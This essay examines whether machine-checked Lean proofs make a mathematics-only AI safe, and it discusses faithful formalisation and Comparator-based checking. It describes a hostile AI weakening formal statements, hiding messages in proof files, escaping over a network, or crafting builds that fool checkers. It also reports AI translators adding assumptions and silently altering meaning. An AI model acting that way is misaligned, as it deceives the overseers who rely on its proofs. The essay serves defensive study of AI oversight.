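# Machine-checked proofs as a safety argument for mathematics-only AI: what the checking guarantees and what it leaves open

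## How proof checkers work and why they seem to make an AI safe

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean and Rocq are two widely used examples. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to settle doubts about long and difficult proofs. AI systems now also write proofs in them, some far longer than anyone is likely to read.

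This practice has led to an argument about AI safety. Researchers often cannot tell whether a capable AI system has the aims its makers intended. A mathematics-only system, which is meant to know only mathematics and output only mathematical results, seems to avoid this problem. A small program can check every proof the system gives, so nobody has to trust the system, and its aims no longer seem to matter. Whether they matter depends on exactly what a proof checker does.

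### A small theorem in Lean

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, use a theorem that fits on two lines. With its variables written out, it reads:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. It begins with two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and a proof h that both hold (the sign ∧ means "and"). The claim, which follows the last colon, is that q and p both hold. The second line is the proof. `h.right` extracts the proof of q from h, and `h.left` extracts the proof of p. The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of the two joined by "and".

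Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats "whole number" as a type and 7 as an object of that type. Proving a proposition means constructing an object of its type. An implication is the type of functions that turn any proof of the first proposition into a proof of the second. The theorem above is a function that takes any proof of "p and q" and returns a proof of "q and p".

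A part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checkers, describes the procedure. The kernel first confirms that the theorem's name is new and that the statement is well formed, with no undefined variables. It then works out the proof's type from the types of its parts. In the example, `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p, so the whole expression has type q ∧ p. Finally, the kernel compares this type with the statement. Here they match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had put `h.left` first, the computed type would have been p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

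The comparison sometimes involves calculation. Suppose a file defines a number n as odd when there is a k such that n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd then consists of the number k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1, which the kernel can confirm by arithmetic. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) shows that Lean immediately rejects the proof if k = 2 is offered instead, since 2·2 + 1 is 5.

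People seldom write proofs in this raw form. They mostly write tactics, commands that run small programs to build the proof object, and a single tactic can set off a long search. The kernel checks only the finished object, so a reader who wants to believe the proof has to rely only on this small checker, however complicated the search was. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. Lean can also write the finished proof to a plain data file, called a proof export, which a separately written program can check without using any of Lean's code.

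Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes two logically equivalent propositions equal. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when they build the integers out of pairs of natural numbers. The axiom of choice picks an element from any type that has one, without saying which. Users can add their own axioms, but The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that a false or inconsistent axiom undermines every proof that uses it. Someone who declares "1 = 2" as an axiom can then prove any statement, and the kernel will accept each step. To help users catch such problems, Lean records which axioms each proof depends on and can list them with a one-line command. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean turns `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step, into an axiom. The kernel's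 acceptance of a proof therefore establishes only that the statement follows from the listed axioms.

### Why finding is hard and checking is mechanical

The square of an odd number is odd. To prove this from the definition above, someone has to find a number m such that (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1, and m = 2k² + 2k works. Finding this m takes a little thought, but confirming it only requires expanding both sides to get 4k² + 4k + 1.

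The larger the theorem, the harder it is to find a proof compared with checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There are 2¹⁰⁰ binary strings of a hundred digits, or about 10³⁰. A searcher may have to go through all of them, whereas a checker has to read only one. Good searchers reduce the work by dividing it. Finding a proof of length 2n in one piece means searching about 2²ⁿ strings, but if the searcher can guess a useful halfway point, it needs only two searches of about 2ⁿ each. Guessing good halfway points takes mathematical talent, human or artificial, which the checker doesn't need.

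Mike Dodds's slides *Proofs in the wild* (2024) describe most proof tools as a pairing of an untrusted guesser with a trusted checker. Guessing is resource-intensive, partly random and hard to audit, while checking takes few resources, gives the same answer every time and is easy to audit. The slides include generative AI as one more source of guesses, alongside older search programs and human insight. Importantly, this means human insight is untrusted too. The trusted checker, or kernel, receives only definitions, a statement and a proof. It doesn't use the author's name, motives or past record, so a hostile machine that submits the same file as an honest mathematician gets the same verdict.

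Proof checkers are already useful for formal proofs that are too long to be practical to read. The company Math, Inc. gave its AI system Gauss only a research paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. According to Scientific American, Gauss turned the paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, which has since passed verification.

Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count. That is small compared with the rest of Lean, but much more to read than the 300 lines of Python that advocates of the safety argument often say are enough to check a proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, makes this claim while presenting results from several verification languages, including Lean. The 300-line figure comes from Metamath, a proof system with a much simpler language.

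The other qualification is that Lean's kernel rejects some valid proofs, though rarely, as van Doorn and Buzzard (2019) discuss in an exchange on the Lean community's forum. The author of a proof can always get round the problem by spelling out more of it, and van Doorn had never met a case in practice. A rejection therefore does not show that the theorem is false. This kind of error is tolerable for safety, because it can lose a theorem but does not let an invalid proof through. The safety argument depends on the kernel accepting only valid proofs.

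### The safety argument in five premises

Suppose now that the guesser is a very capable AI system and that its aims may be bad. People state the case for using it anyway in different ways, usually in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The formal statement says what people think it says.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. Nothing leaves the system except checked proofs.
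4. A true theorem does no harm.
5. The system affects the world only through its output.

Conclusion: the system is safe, even if its aims are bad.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Given the first two premises and acceptable axioms, the theorem people read is true. The third premise is that people receive nothing else from the system, and the fourth is that a true theorem cannot hurt them. The fifth rules out every other way the system could cause harm. The argument is attractive because none of its premises concern the system's aims. Most work on AI safety tries to discover or shape those aims, which is hard and uncertain, and this argument appears to make that unnecessary.

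But proof checking bears on only one of the five premises, premise 2, which it supports directly. A kernel is a short program with a single job, so experts can inspect it and other programmers can write rival versions to compare with it. They have found errors in kernels, but people can at least investigate and improve this premise. Even a perfect kernel would leave the other four just as doubtful.

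The odd-number example bears on premise 1. If someone mistakenly defines n as odd when n = 2k for some k, the kernel will correctly accept a proof that 4 is odd, because the statement is true under that definition. The kernel compares the proof with the statement, but it has nothing to compare the statement itself with.

Premise 3 concerns what the operators allow out of the system. If they also read the system's explanations, its failed attempts or the comments in its code, then more than checked proofs is leaving the system, even if the kernel accepts every proof. The premise also has to cover the contents of the proof file, because a file can pass the check and still contain a message. In the two-line theorem above, the author could replace the name `h` with any other name, even an English sentence with the words run together, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

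The difficulty with premise 4 is what readers can do with a true theorem. For example, a theorem might correctly state that a certain short procedure quickly factors large numbers, and anyone who read it could then break encryption that relies on factoring being slow. The kernel does not check how people will use a result.

Premise 5 is about the machine that found the proof, but the kernel checks only the finished file, perhaps on a different computer weeks later. If, during its search, the system copied itself over a network connection left open by mistake, the proof would look no different.

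None of this is a fault in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and prescribes stricter checks for them. It also lists assumptions that remain even after the strictest check, including that Lean's logic is sound and that the statement contains no human error. These assumptions all concern whether the intended theorem has a proof. Whether it is wise to publish the theorem, or to run the system that found it, is outside the document's scope.

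It helps to keep apart three claims that discussions of the subject often run together.

| Claim | What it is about | Premises it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | One mathematical statement | 1 and 2 |
| The output is harmless | Everything that reaches the readers, and what they do with it | 1 to 4 |
| The system is safe | The machine and all its effects, including those nobody asked for | 1 to 5 |

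It is easy to move from the first claim to the last without justifying the step. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. This is true of theorems, provided the checker works, but it bears on safety only when the theorem correctly states that something is safe. The safety argument therefore depends entirely on premise 1. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls the soundness of the kernel essential for AI safety. That claim is more defensible, since something can be essential without being enough.

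### Who has made the argument

The idea of getting proofs from an untrusted AI is older than the systems that could supply them. In his 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano proposed a way to extract proofs even from a hostile superintelligence. He conceded that a valid proof might still carry an encoded threat, and he later added a note withdrawing the scheme.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) is the fullest early treatment of mathematics in particular. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through the person who uses it. Sarma and Hay wanted researchers to be able to study this idea rigorously on an existing technology. They proposed treating computer algebra systems, programs such as Maple and Mathematica that solve equations and calculate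 integrals, as primitive "domain-specific oracles" for mathematics. They ruled out the consumer question-answering systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, because these differed too much in their construction.

Sarma and Hay give examples of mistakes these oracles make. One system, asked to solve an equation containing a fraction of polynomials, answered x = 1, where the fraction is undefined. The system had simplified the fraction before solving the equation, which removed the evidence that x could not be 1. (Simplifying (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0 would cause the same error.) Another example is the integral of xⁿ. The standard answer, xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), fails when n = −1, where the correct answer is a logarithm. Programs of this kind are large collections of algorithms behind a single interface, and errors arise where the algorithms interact.

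Sarma and Hay's remedy was to combine computer algebra systems with proof assistants. They describe an example in which neither kind of program could prove alone that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The proof assistant Isabelle set up the proof by induction, and Maple expanded the polynomial (n + 1)⁵ that the induction step required. How far such a combination can be trusted depends on its design. If the proof assistant accepts the algebra system's results without checking them, the combination is no more reliable than the algebra system. At the other extreme, researchers have built an algebra system inside a proof assistant, which then proves every simplification correct. This gives the full guarantee but requires redoing software that took hundreds of person-years to write.

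The strongest case for a mathematical oracle is that it can act only through its user, who can check its answers mechanically. Sarma and Hay claimed less. They thought flaws in a mathematical oracle carried no inherent risk so long as people used it only for mathematics, but they warned that a larger, more general system containing the oracle might exploit the same flaws to give answers its users could not verify. They presented robust mathematics as a complement to methods for controlling AI, since it leaves a misbehaving system fewer loopholes. They also expected computer algebra to stay useful in its own right and saw little reason to think machine learning would absorb it, but the nearest thing to a mathematical oracle today is a learned model that writes Lean.

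Advocates of provably safe systems want to use proofs for more than mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro propose having powerful AI write ordinary software along with a proof that the software meets a specification. People could then run the software without running or trusting the AI. The strongest argument for this proposal is that the proof's validity does not depend on whether the AI that wrote it had good intentions.

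A third group regards formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to establish what programs do, as a form of oversight. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* starts from the observation that AI generates material far more easily than anyone can audit it. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel suggests asking an AI to prove that its work has the properties people require, then having a theorem prover check the proof. Von Hippel acknowledges that the method covers only what people can prove or disprove, and that it would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

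Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the best case for this approach, using Fermat's Last Theorem as the example. The proof is hundreds of pages long and most mathematicians could not audit it, but the formal statement takes only a few lines. If the kernel checks the proof, a person has only to check that those lines express Fermat's claim. Oversight can then keep up with an AI that produces proofs faster than anyone can read them. Miranda acknowledges that checking the statement is not trivial, and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

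## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

The first premise of the safety argument is that the formal statement means what people think it means. No checker can confirm this, because what a person had in mind is not a formal text. Someone could write the intended meaning out in Lean and have the kernel compare the two versions, but the same question would arise about the new version. At some point a person has to read the code and judge whether it matches the idea. Mathematicians call a formal statement faithful if it does.

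### Errors that block a proof and errors that help one

Even a statement as short as Fermat's Last Theorem can be formalized incorrectly. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. The code means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code omits Fermat's condition that the numbers be positive.

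An error like this does little damage, because a sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. People lose time, but they don't end up believing anything untrue. The dangerous errors make a statement easier to prove. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, has a small example. The intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, and the formal version is:

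```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The theorem assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number satisfies both hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuously true. It applies to no number, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A reader who saw only the theorem's name and that the kernel had accepted the proof would think Lean had confirmed the fact about primes.

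The impossible condition can also sit inside a definition, where it is harder to notice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's open-source collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean and gives examples of errors that contributors have corrected. In one example, a contributor wanted to define the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. This wrongly excluded x + 1, because its coefficient of x² is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has coefficients of 0 above its highest power, so none satisfied the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuous.

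A misstatement can also be provable without being vacuous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded set) reaches a maximum. If the formal version omits "non-empty", it is false and a prover cannot prove it. But suppose the translator instead swaps two quantifiers. The correct version is that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. The swapped version is that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y itself. A prover can prove both versions, so its success does not distinguish them. Later proofs may then cite the trivial statement as if it were the intended theorem.

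### How much there is to read

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers and powers, which Mathlib, Lean's main human-reviewed library, already defines. Other theorems involve concepts that Mathlib lacks, and someone has to define those first. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code when Buzzard wrote about it in November 2026.

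The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that AI has already proved. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking unchanged, and the finite simple groups are the ones from which all other finite groups are built. The theorem lists them. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, divides the list into three broad kinds (cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, alternating groups and groups of Lie type) plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents produced a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

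Nobody needs to read most of those lines, because the kernel checks them, but people do need to read the statement. It belongs to Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write all the code while people direct and review the plans. By Buzzard's count, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of that library, and about 5,600 of them are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

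These numbers support Miranda's case for formal oversight but also show its limit. A reviewer who reads 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million avoids more than 99.9% of the reading, but the remaining lines are dense, and few people know both Lean and the sporadic groups well enough to judge them. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation avoids this difficulty by giving preference to problems that need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it would exclude much of modern mathematics.

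Even a short formal statement can be the wrong one for the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems with such code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever there was code would therefore have been wrong about 13% of the time. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had published the code as accompanying material and had never claimed that it always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression was that some formalisations were unfinished.

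Famous problems attract people who will compare the formal statement with the original. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow argued that it is much harder to check systematically that Lean has validated an ordinary lemma in a preprint. A referee may be unable to tell whether the formal and informal versions match, and no crowd of experts will help. If a mathematics-only system produced thousands of results, most would be ordinary ones like this.

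### Deciding which problem a proof settles

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth. In January 2026, in Freeman's thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026) on the Lean forum, several users examined a published Lean statement of the problem. It had two alternatives, one saying that smooth solutions exist for all time and the other that they break down. Mirek Olšák disproved the Lean versions of both in a few lines.

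Existence failed because the statement defined the duration of a solution as a real number and then required it to equal infinity. Breakdown failed because anyone writing a proof could choose the region that the fluid occupies, including the empty set. The statement's author had supplied a default region, apparently believing that this fixed it. The equations hold trivially in a region with no points, so Olšák could always produce a "solution" that lasted longer, and nothing ever broke down. Olšák jokingly presented the result as a full solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted both errors, worried that an AI system might find the same trick and bury it in a long, respectable-looking proof.

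Skrivan then drafted a better version and ran into a question about the problem itself. The usual existence claim assumes no outside force acts on the fluid, but the breakdown claim allows one, so the second is not the negation of the first. Eric Wieser went back to the institute's official text, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Skrivan wrote out all four separately and submitted them to the Formal Conjectures collection.

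Eight months later OpenAI's agents proved two of the four, C and D. They showed that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a singularity in finite time, which is a point where the solution stops being smooth. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took its Lean statement from the collection and changed only such things as imports and notation. So people outside the company wrote the formal statement, and anyone can compare it with the official text.

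Lean could not settle whether this counted as solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* doubted that it did, citing the outside force and OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize. The official wording seems to answer this doubt, since proving any of the four statements is enough and C is one of them. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that wording, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved. But C leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, which some people may have thought was the question.

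Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, needed a similar judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). But the prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and this remained open. The kernel could confirm that a certain mathematical object exists, but people had to judge that the object was Yang–Mills theory and that its existence was half of the official problem.

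### How often AI translation goes wrong

AI systems increasingly write the formal statements as well as the proofs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems formalize 227 statements from four university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, wrote code that Lean accepted as well formed for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges from different companies accepted the code as faithful for only 57.7%. Three human reviewers checked all 67 outputs that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and by majority they confirmed 54 as mistranslations, nearly a quarter of all the statements.

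Much of the trouble came from the error messages. They greatly increased the share of statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the increase was statements that the judges rejected. When Lean reports an error in a faithful but badly written statement, an agent can remove the error either by repairing the code or by changing the statement's meaning.

Newer models do far better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Across 454 attempts, the judge rejected 54 outputs, and a review of those found only 4 real translation errors. The true number is probably somewhat higher, though not by enough to account for the improvement. In the earlier tests, a human expert found 3 unfaithful statements among 70 that both AI judges had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two models that carried out the review, so it was partly checking its own work.

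Research papers are harder than textbooks. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, with proofs. Every project compiled with no missing steps. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper, and judged 21 of 494 items unfaithful. Thirteen papers had no unfaithful items, while one had 6 out of 24. A separate AI agent had already compared each statement with its source and sent faulty ones back for repair, but the system could add assumptions to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it. Some of these assumptions were conditions that the paper had left implicit, but others were key facts that the system was supposed to prove.

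*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar tendency to favour what works in a system that checks students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the system unfaithful to 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about ten times as high. In twelve cases, it silently corrected a student's small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, because the faulty version would not compile. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. For anyone using such a tool to find mistakes, failures on incorrect steps matter most.

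Human review does not bring the rate to zero either. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures, who require human review of every contribution, audited a fixed set of 100 of their statements and found at least 14 unfaithful. Of these, 7 had small changes that left the problem at least as hard as the original, 4 were impossible to prove as written, and 3 weakened the claim. Most of the errors would not have led anyone to believe a false result, which fits the Fermat example, but the 3 weakened claims are the main concern for a safety argument.

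### Erdős problems solved as misstated

AI companies like to test their systems on the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left, many of which are in Formal Conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 misstatements across the whole collection. Of these, 252 were translation errors. In 23 cases the source relied on a convention it did not mention, and in 16 the source was wrong or had been copied wrongly.

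Problem 918 is an example of bad copying. It asks about colouring the points of an infinite graph so that no two connected points share a colour. Can a graph with ℵ₂ points need ℵ₂ colours while every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs ℵ₀? (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes, in increasing order.) A draft Lean version took this to mean exactly ℵ₀. But if a "part" may leave out connections, any ℵ₁ points with all their connections removed need only one colour, so no such graph exists. Even when the parts had to keep all their connections, Google DeepMind's proving system AlphaProof found a trivial solution. Erdős had asked for *at most* ℵ₀ colours in a 1968 paper with András Hajnal, but a 1969 paper left out "at most", so AlphaProof had correctly solved a version of the problem that he did not intend.

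The published wording of Erdős Problem 728 was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, while it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January, and mathematicians now regard the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously. People had to interpret the question before they could say whether the machine had answered it.

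Formalising a problem can improve its original statement. Attempts to formalise Problem 978 showed that the question needed several extra conditions, and its published wording now includes them. Errors in a formal statement can also be harmless. The Lean version of Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof also covered the intended version.

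### Ways of reviewing a statement

The basic method is for an expert to read the formal statement, and every other method needs this at some point. It fails when the definitions are long or the reader is tired. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Formal Conjectures, admitted in Freeman's thread to having approved wrong statements the week before. Experts also disagree about what counts as a faithful statement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One dispute was over whether a Lean statement had to mention a property that the object's type already guaranteed.

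A test lemma is a small fact that should hold if a definition is right. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, an obvious test is to prove that x + 1 is one of them, and the failed attempt would have exposed the error. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such tests. A wrong definition can still pass, because authors test only what they think of. For example, proving that a group has the right number of elements does not always show that its definition is right. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) covers the orthogonal and symplectic groups, two infinite families that contain different groups of equal size. Höhn had to count certain classes of elements to tell them apart.

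If two people write the statement separately and someone then proves in Lean that the versions are equivalent, this catches slips that a single author would miss. A failure to find such a proof is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had software compare 183 pairs of accepted translations, and it proved 113 equivalent but could not settle the other 70. Two authors can also make the same mistake. For example, anyone who copied Problem 918 from the 1969 paper would have copied the missing "at most" too. Using several AI models as authors or judges has the same drawback, because different models tend to make similar errors.

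Reviewers can also check a formal statement by deriving known consequences from it. The correct theorem about primes implies that 7 is odd, but the version with p = 4 implies nothing about 7. This method catches statements that are too weak, which a successful proof cannot do. It does not catch a conjecture that is too strong, because a false statement implies everything, including the right consequences. It is also of limited help with a new theorem, because nobody yet knows the consequences of the part people most want to rely on.

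Finally, automated provers can search for errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and when they inspect its successes they mostly find misstatements. Wieser similarly suggested adding the known partial results on Navier–Stokes, because an AI system would reach those long before the main problem and would probably expose any errors on the way. But a prover exposes a misstatement only if it can prove or disprove the misstated version, so an error can stay hidden for years if that version is very hard.

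### Whether a successful proof supports its own definitions

Buzzard writes that Axiom's code proving the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had made a slip in defining one of the sporadic groups, so that the definition described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist. A slip in a long, delicate definition is much more likely to make a true theorem false than to leave it true, so a proof rules out a large share of honest mistakes.

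It does not rule out mistakes that make the list too long. If one entry had a condition so loose that every finite simple group met it, the theorem would be trivial. An overly strict definition of "simple" would also make the theorem easier, because fewer groups would have to be on the list. In a 2025 discussion of automatic formalisation on the Lean forum, Jason Rute gave a toy example of a true but useless statement. To state that one half is less than one, an AI system might write `1/2 < 1`. Lean treats these as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the statement means 0 < 1. The proof succeeds, and the error appears only when a later step needs the real number one half and cannot use the lemma.

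A long development like the classification contains many such later steps, which is some reassurance. The agents followed the published proof through about a hundred milestones, though Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and had to take another route. If the basic definitions had been badly wrong, the published arguments would probably have stopped working much earlier. This is stronger evidence for the definitions that the proof uses heavily than for those that appear only in the final list.

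The reasoning so far assumes that errors are accidental. A proof is good evidence for a definition only if the proof would have been unlikely had the definition been wrong. This condition fails when one system writes both and succeeds whenever the kernel accepts the result, because the system can keep changing the definitions until it finds a proof. The optimisation papers show a mild form of this. The system added assumptions just where it could not find a proof, so its errors made theorems easier to prove rather than false. This required no bad intentions, but a hostile system could do the same deliberately and choose a flaw that would pass the tests it expected people to run. A successful proof would still show that the statement was true, but it would be almost no evidence that the statement was strong enough.

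Some AI systems already write both the formal statement and the proof. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), mathematicians gave Axiom's prover a description of the problem in ordinary language and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. The system returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the statement says what was meant, because the proof is not evidence that it does.

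It is better for someone other than the solver to write the statement before the proof is attempted. Rute notes that the tools for comparing a proof with its intended statement need a trusted party to write the main theorem. Johan Commelin likewise said on the Lean forum in 2024 that people should write the statement of the classification by hand, even if AI did the proofs. The trusted party must also not leave any important part of the statement for the solver to define. Lean's documentation for Comparator, one of these tools, describes a problem that asks whether a conjecture is true and lets the solver define the answer. The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself, then prove the two equivalent without establishing whether the conjecture is true.

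Writing the formal statement before a solution exists has worked for several major results. Formal Conjectures contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem before anyone solved them, and formal proofs checked against those statements later confirmed the announced solutions. A prover that did not write the statement cannot have chosen its errors, but a strong one may still find a loophole that the human writers left, as Olšák did with the empty region.

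For the classification, people could still do much of this work afterwards. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, formally stated the theorem in an earlier version of Lean, long before there was a formal proof. Höhn has separately constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that these agree with the groups in Tau Ceti, a shared error would become unlikely for those 15. The other 11, including the Monster, the largest, would still need checking.

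This works for theorems that people have already stated. When an AI system proposes its own theorem with new definitions, nobody has written down what the theorem should state, so reviewers can compare the formal statement only with the system's own explanation of it.

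## Checking a proof from an untrusted system, with the Riemann hypothesis as the example

Once people agree on a formal statement, they still have to check that the AI system has proved it. The kernel can check a finished proof, but an AI system usually delivers Lean source code, sometimes in thousands of files, and Lean has to run that code to produce the proof. A dishonest author can therefore write code that misleads the people who run it or damages their computers.

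On his blog, Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? The last three are separate questions because code can compile without proving the statement people care about, and it can appear to prove that statement without containing a valid proof.

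### Why a successful build is weak evidence

To build a Lean project, a user runs a command that compiles its files and reports any errors. If the author is honest, a build without errors is good evidence, because Lean normally sends each theorem to the kernel as it compiles. But such a build can mislead even an honest author. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, warns that a build may skip the file with the main theorem if no other file imports it. Beginners also confuse a statement with its proof. Lean lets anyone define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it.

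A dishonest author has more ways to make a false result look verified. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents seven tiny files that all build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appears to prove that 1 is prime, and one is honest. Two of the six tricks use a placeholder or an added axiom, and listing the axioms each proof uses exposes both. Another makes Lean skip the kernel, so the flaw appears only when someone runs the compiled proof through a kernel. The remaining three change definitions so that a familiar formula means something else. Every kernel accepts them because the proofs are valid for the altered meanings. To catch them, someone has to read the definitions or compare them with trusted ones.

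### What the official guidance recommends

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks depending on how far the user trusts the author. An honest author is trying to produce a valid proof but may make mistakes or use buggy tactics. A malicious author tries to mislead the user, exploit bugs or take over the computer. The reference describes four checks, each adding to the protection of the one before.

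| Check | What it newly protects against | Whom or what the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build the project, or look for the two blue ticks beside the theorem | Missing steps in this theorem, and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of all imported code, including any axioms they added |
| List the axioms | Missing steps and added axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | The honesty of those authors |
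| Send the compiled files through the kernel again | Code that adds theorems without a kernel check, and bugs in how Lean keeps track of what it has checked | That the authors are not skilled attackers |
| Run Comparator with several checkers | Deliberately misleading proofs, and bugs that only some of the checkers share | The trusted statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself and Lean's logic |

In all four cases, the user also has to trust that the formal statement says what was meant.

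The third check is the easiest to overrate because it runs the real kernel on every theorem. But it reads Lean's compiled files without validating their format, so an attacker can craft a file that corrupts the program reading it. The user also has to build the project first, which runs the attacker's code. If that code takes over the computer, no later check on the same computer can be trusted.

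An earlier version of the Lean Language Reference recommended Comparator only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. At that time, Comparator ran only the official kernel. The current version of the reference adds unaligned AI to the high-risk cases and tells users to run several independent checkers whenever a proof may be malicious. A mathematics-only system whose aims are in doubt is a high-risk case, so only the fourth check is adequate for it.

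### The procedure in order

Before anyone compiles the submission, a trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The documentation for Lean's Comparator tool calls this file the challenge and the submitted code the solution. The order matters because compiling the solution could run code that secretly edits the challenge. Comparator would then correctly report a match with the wrong statement.

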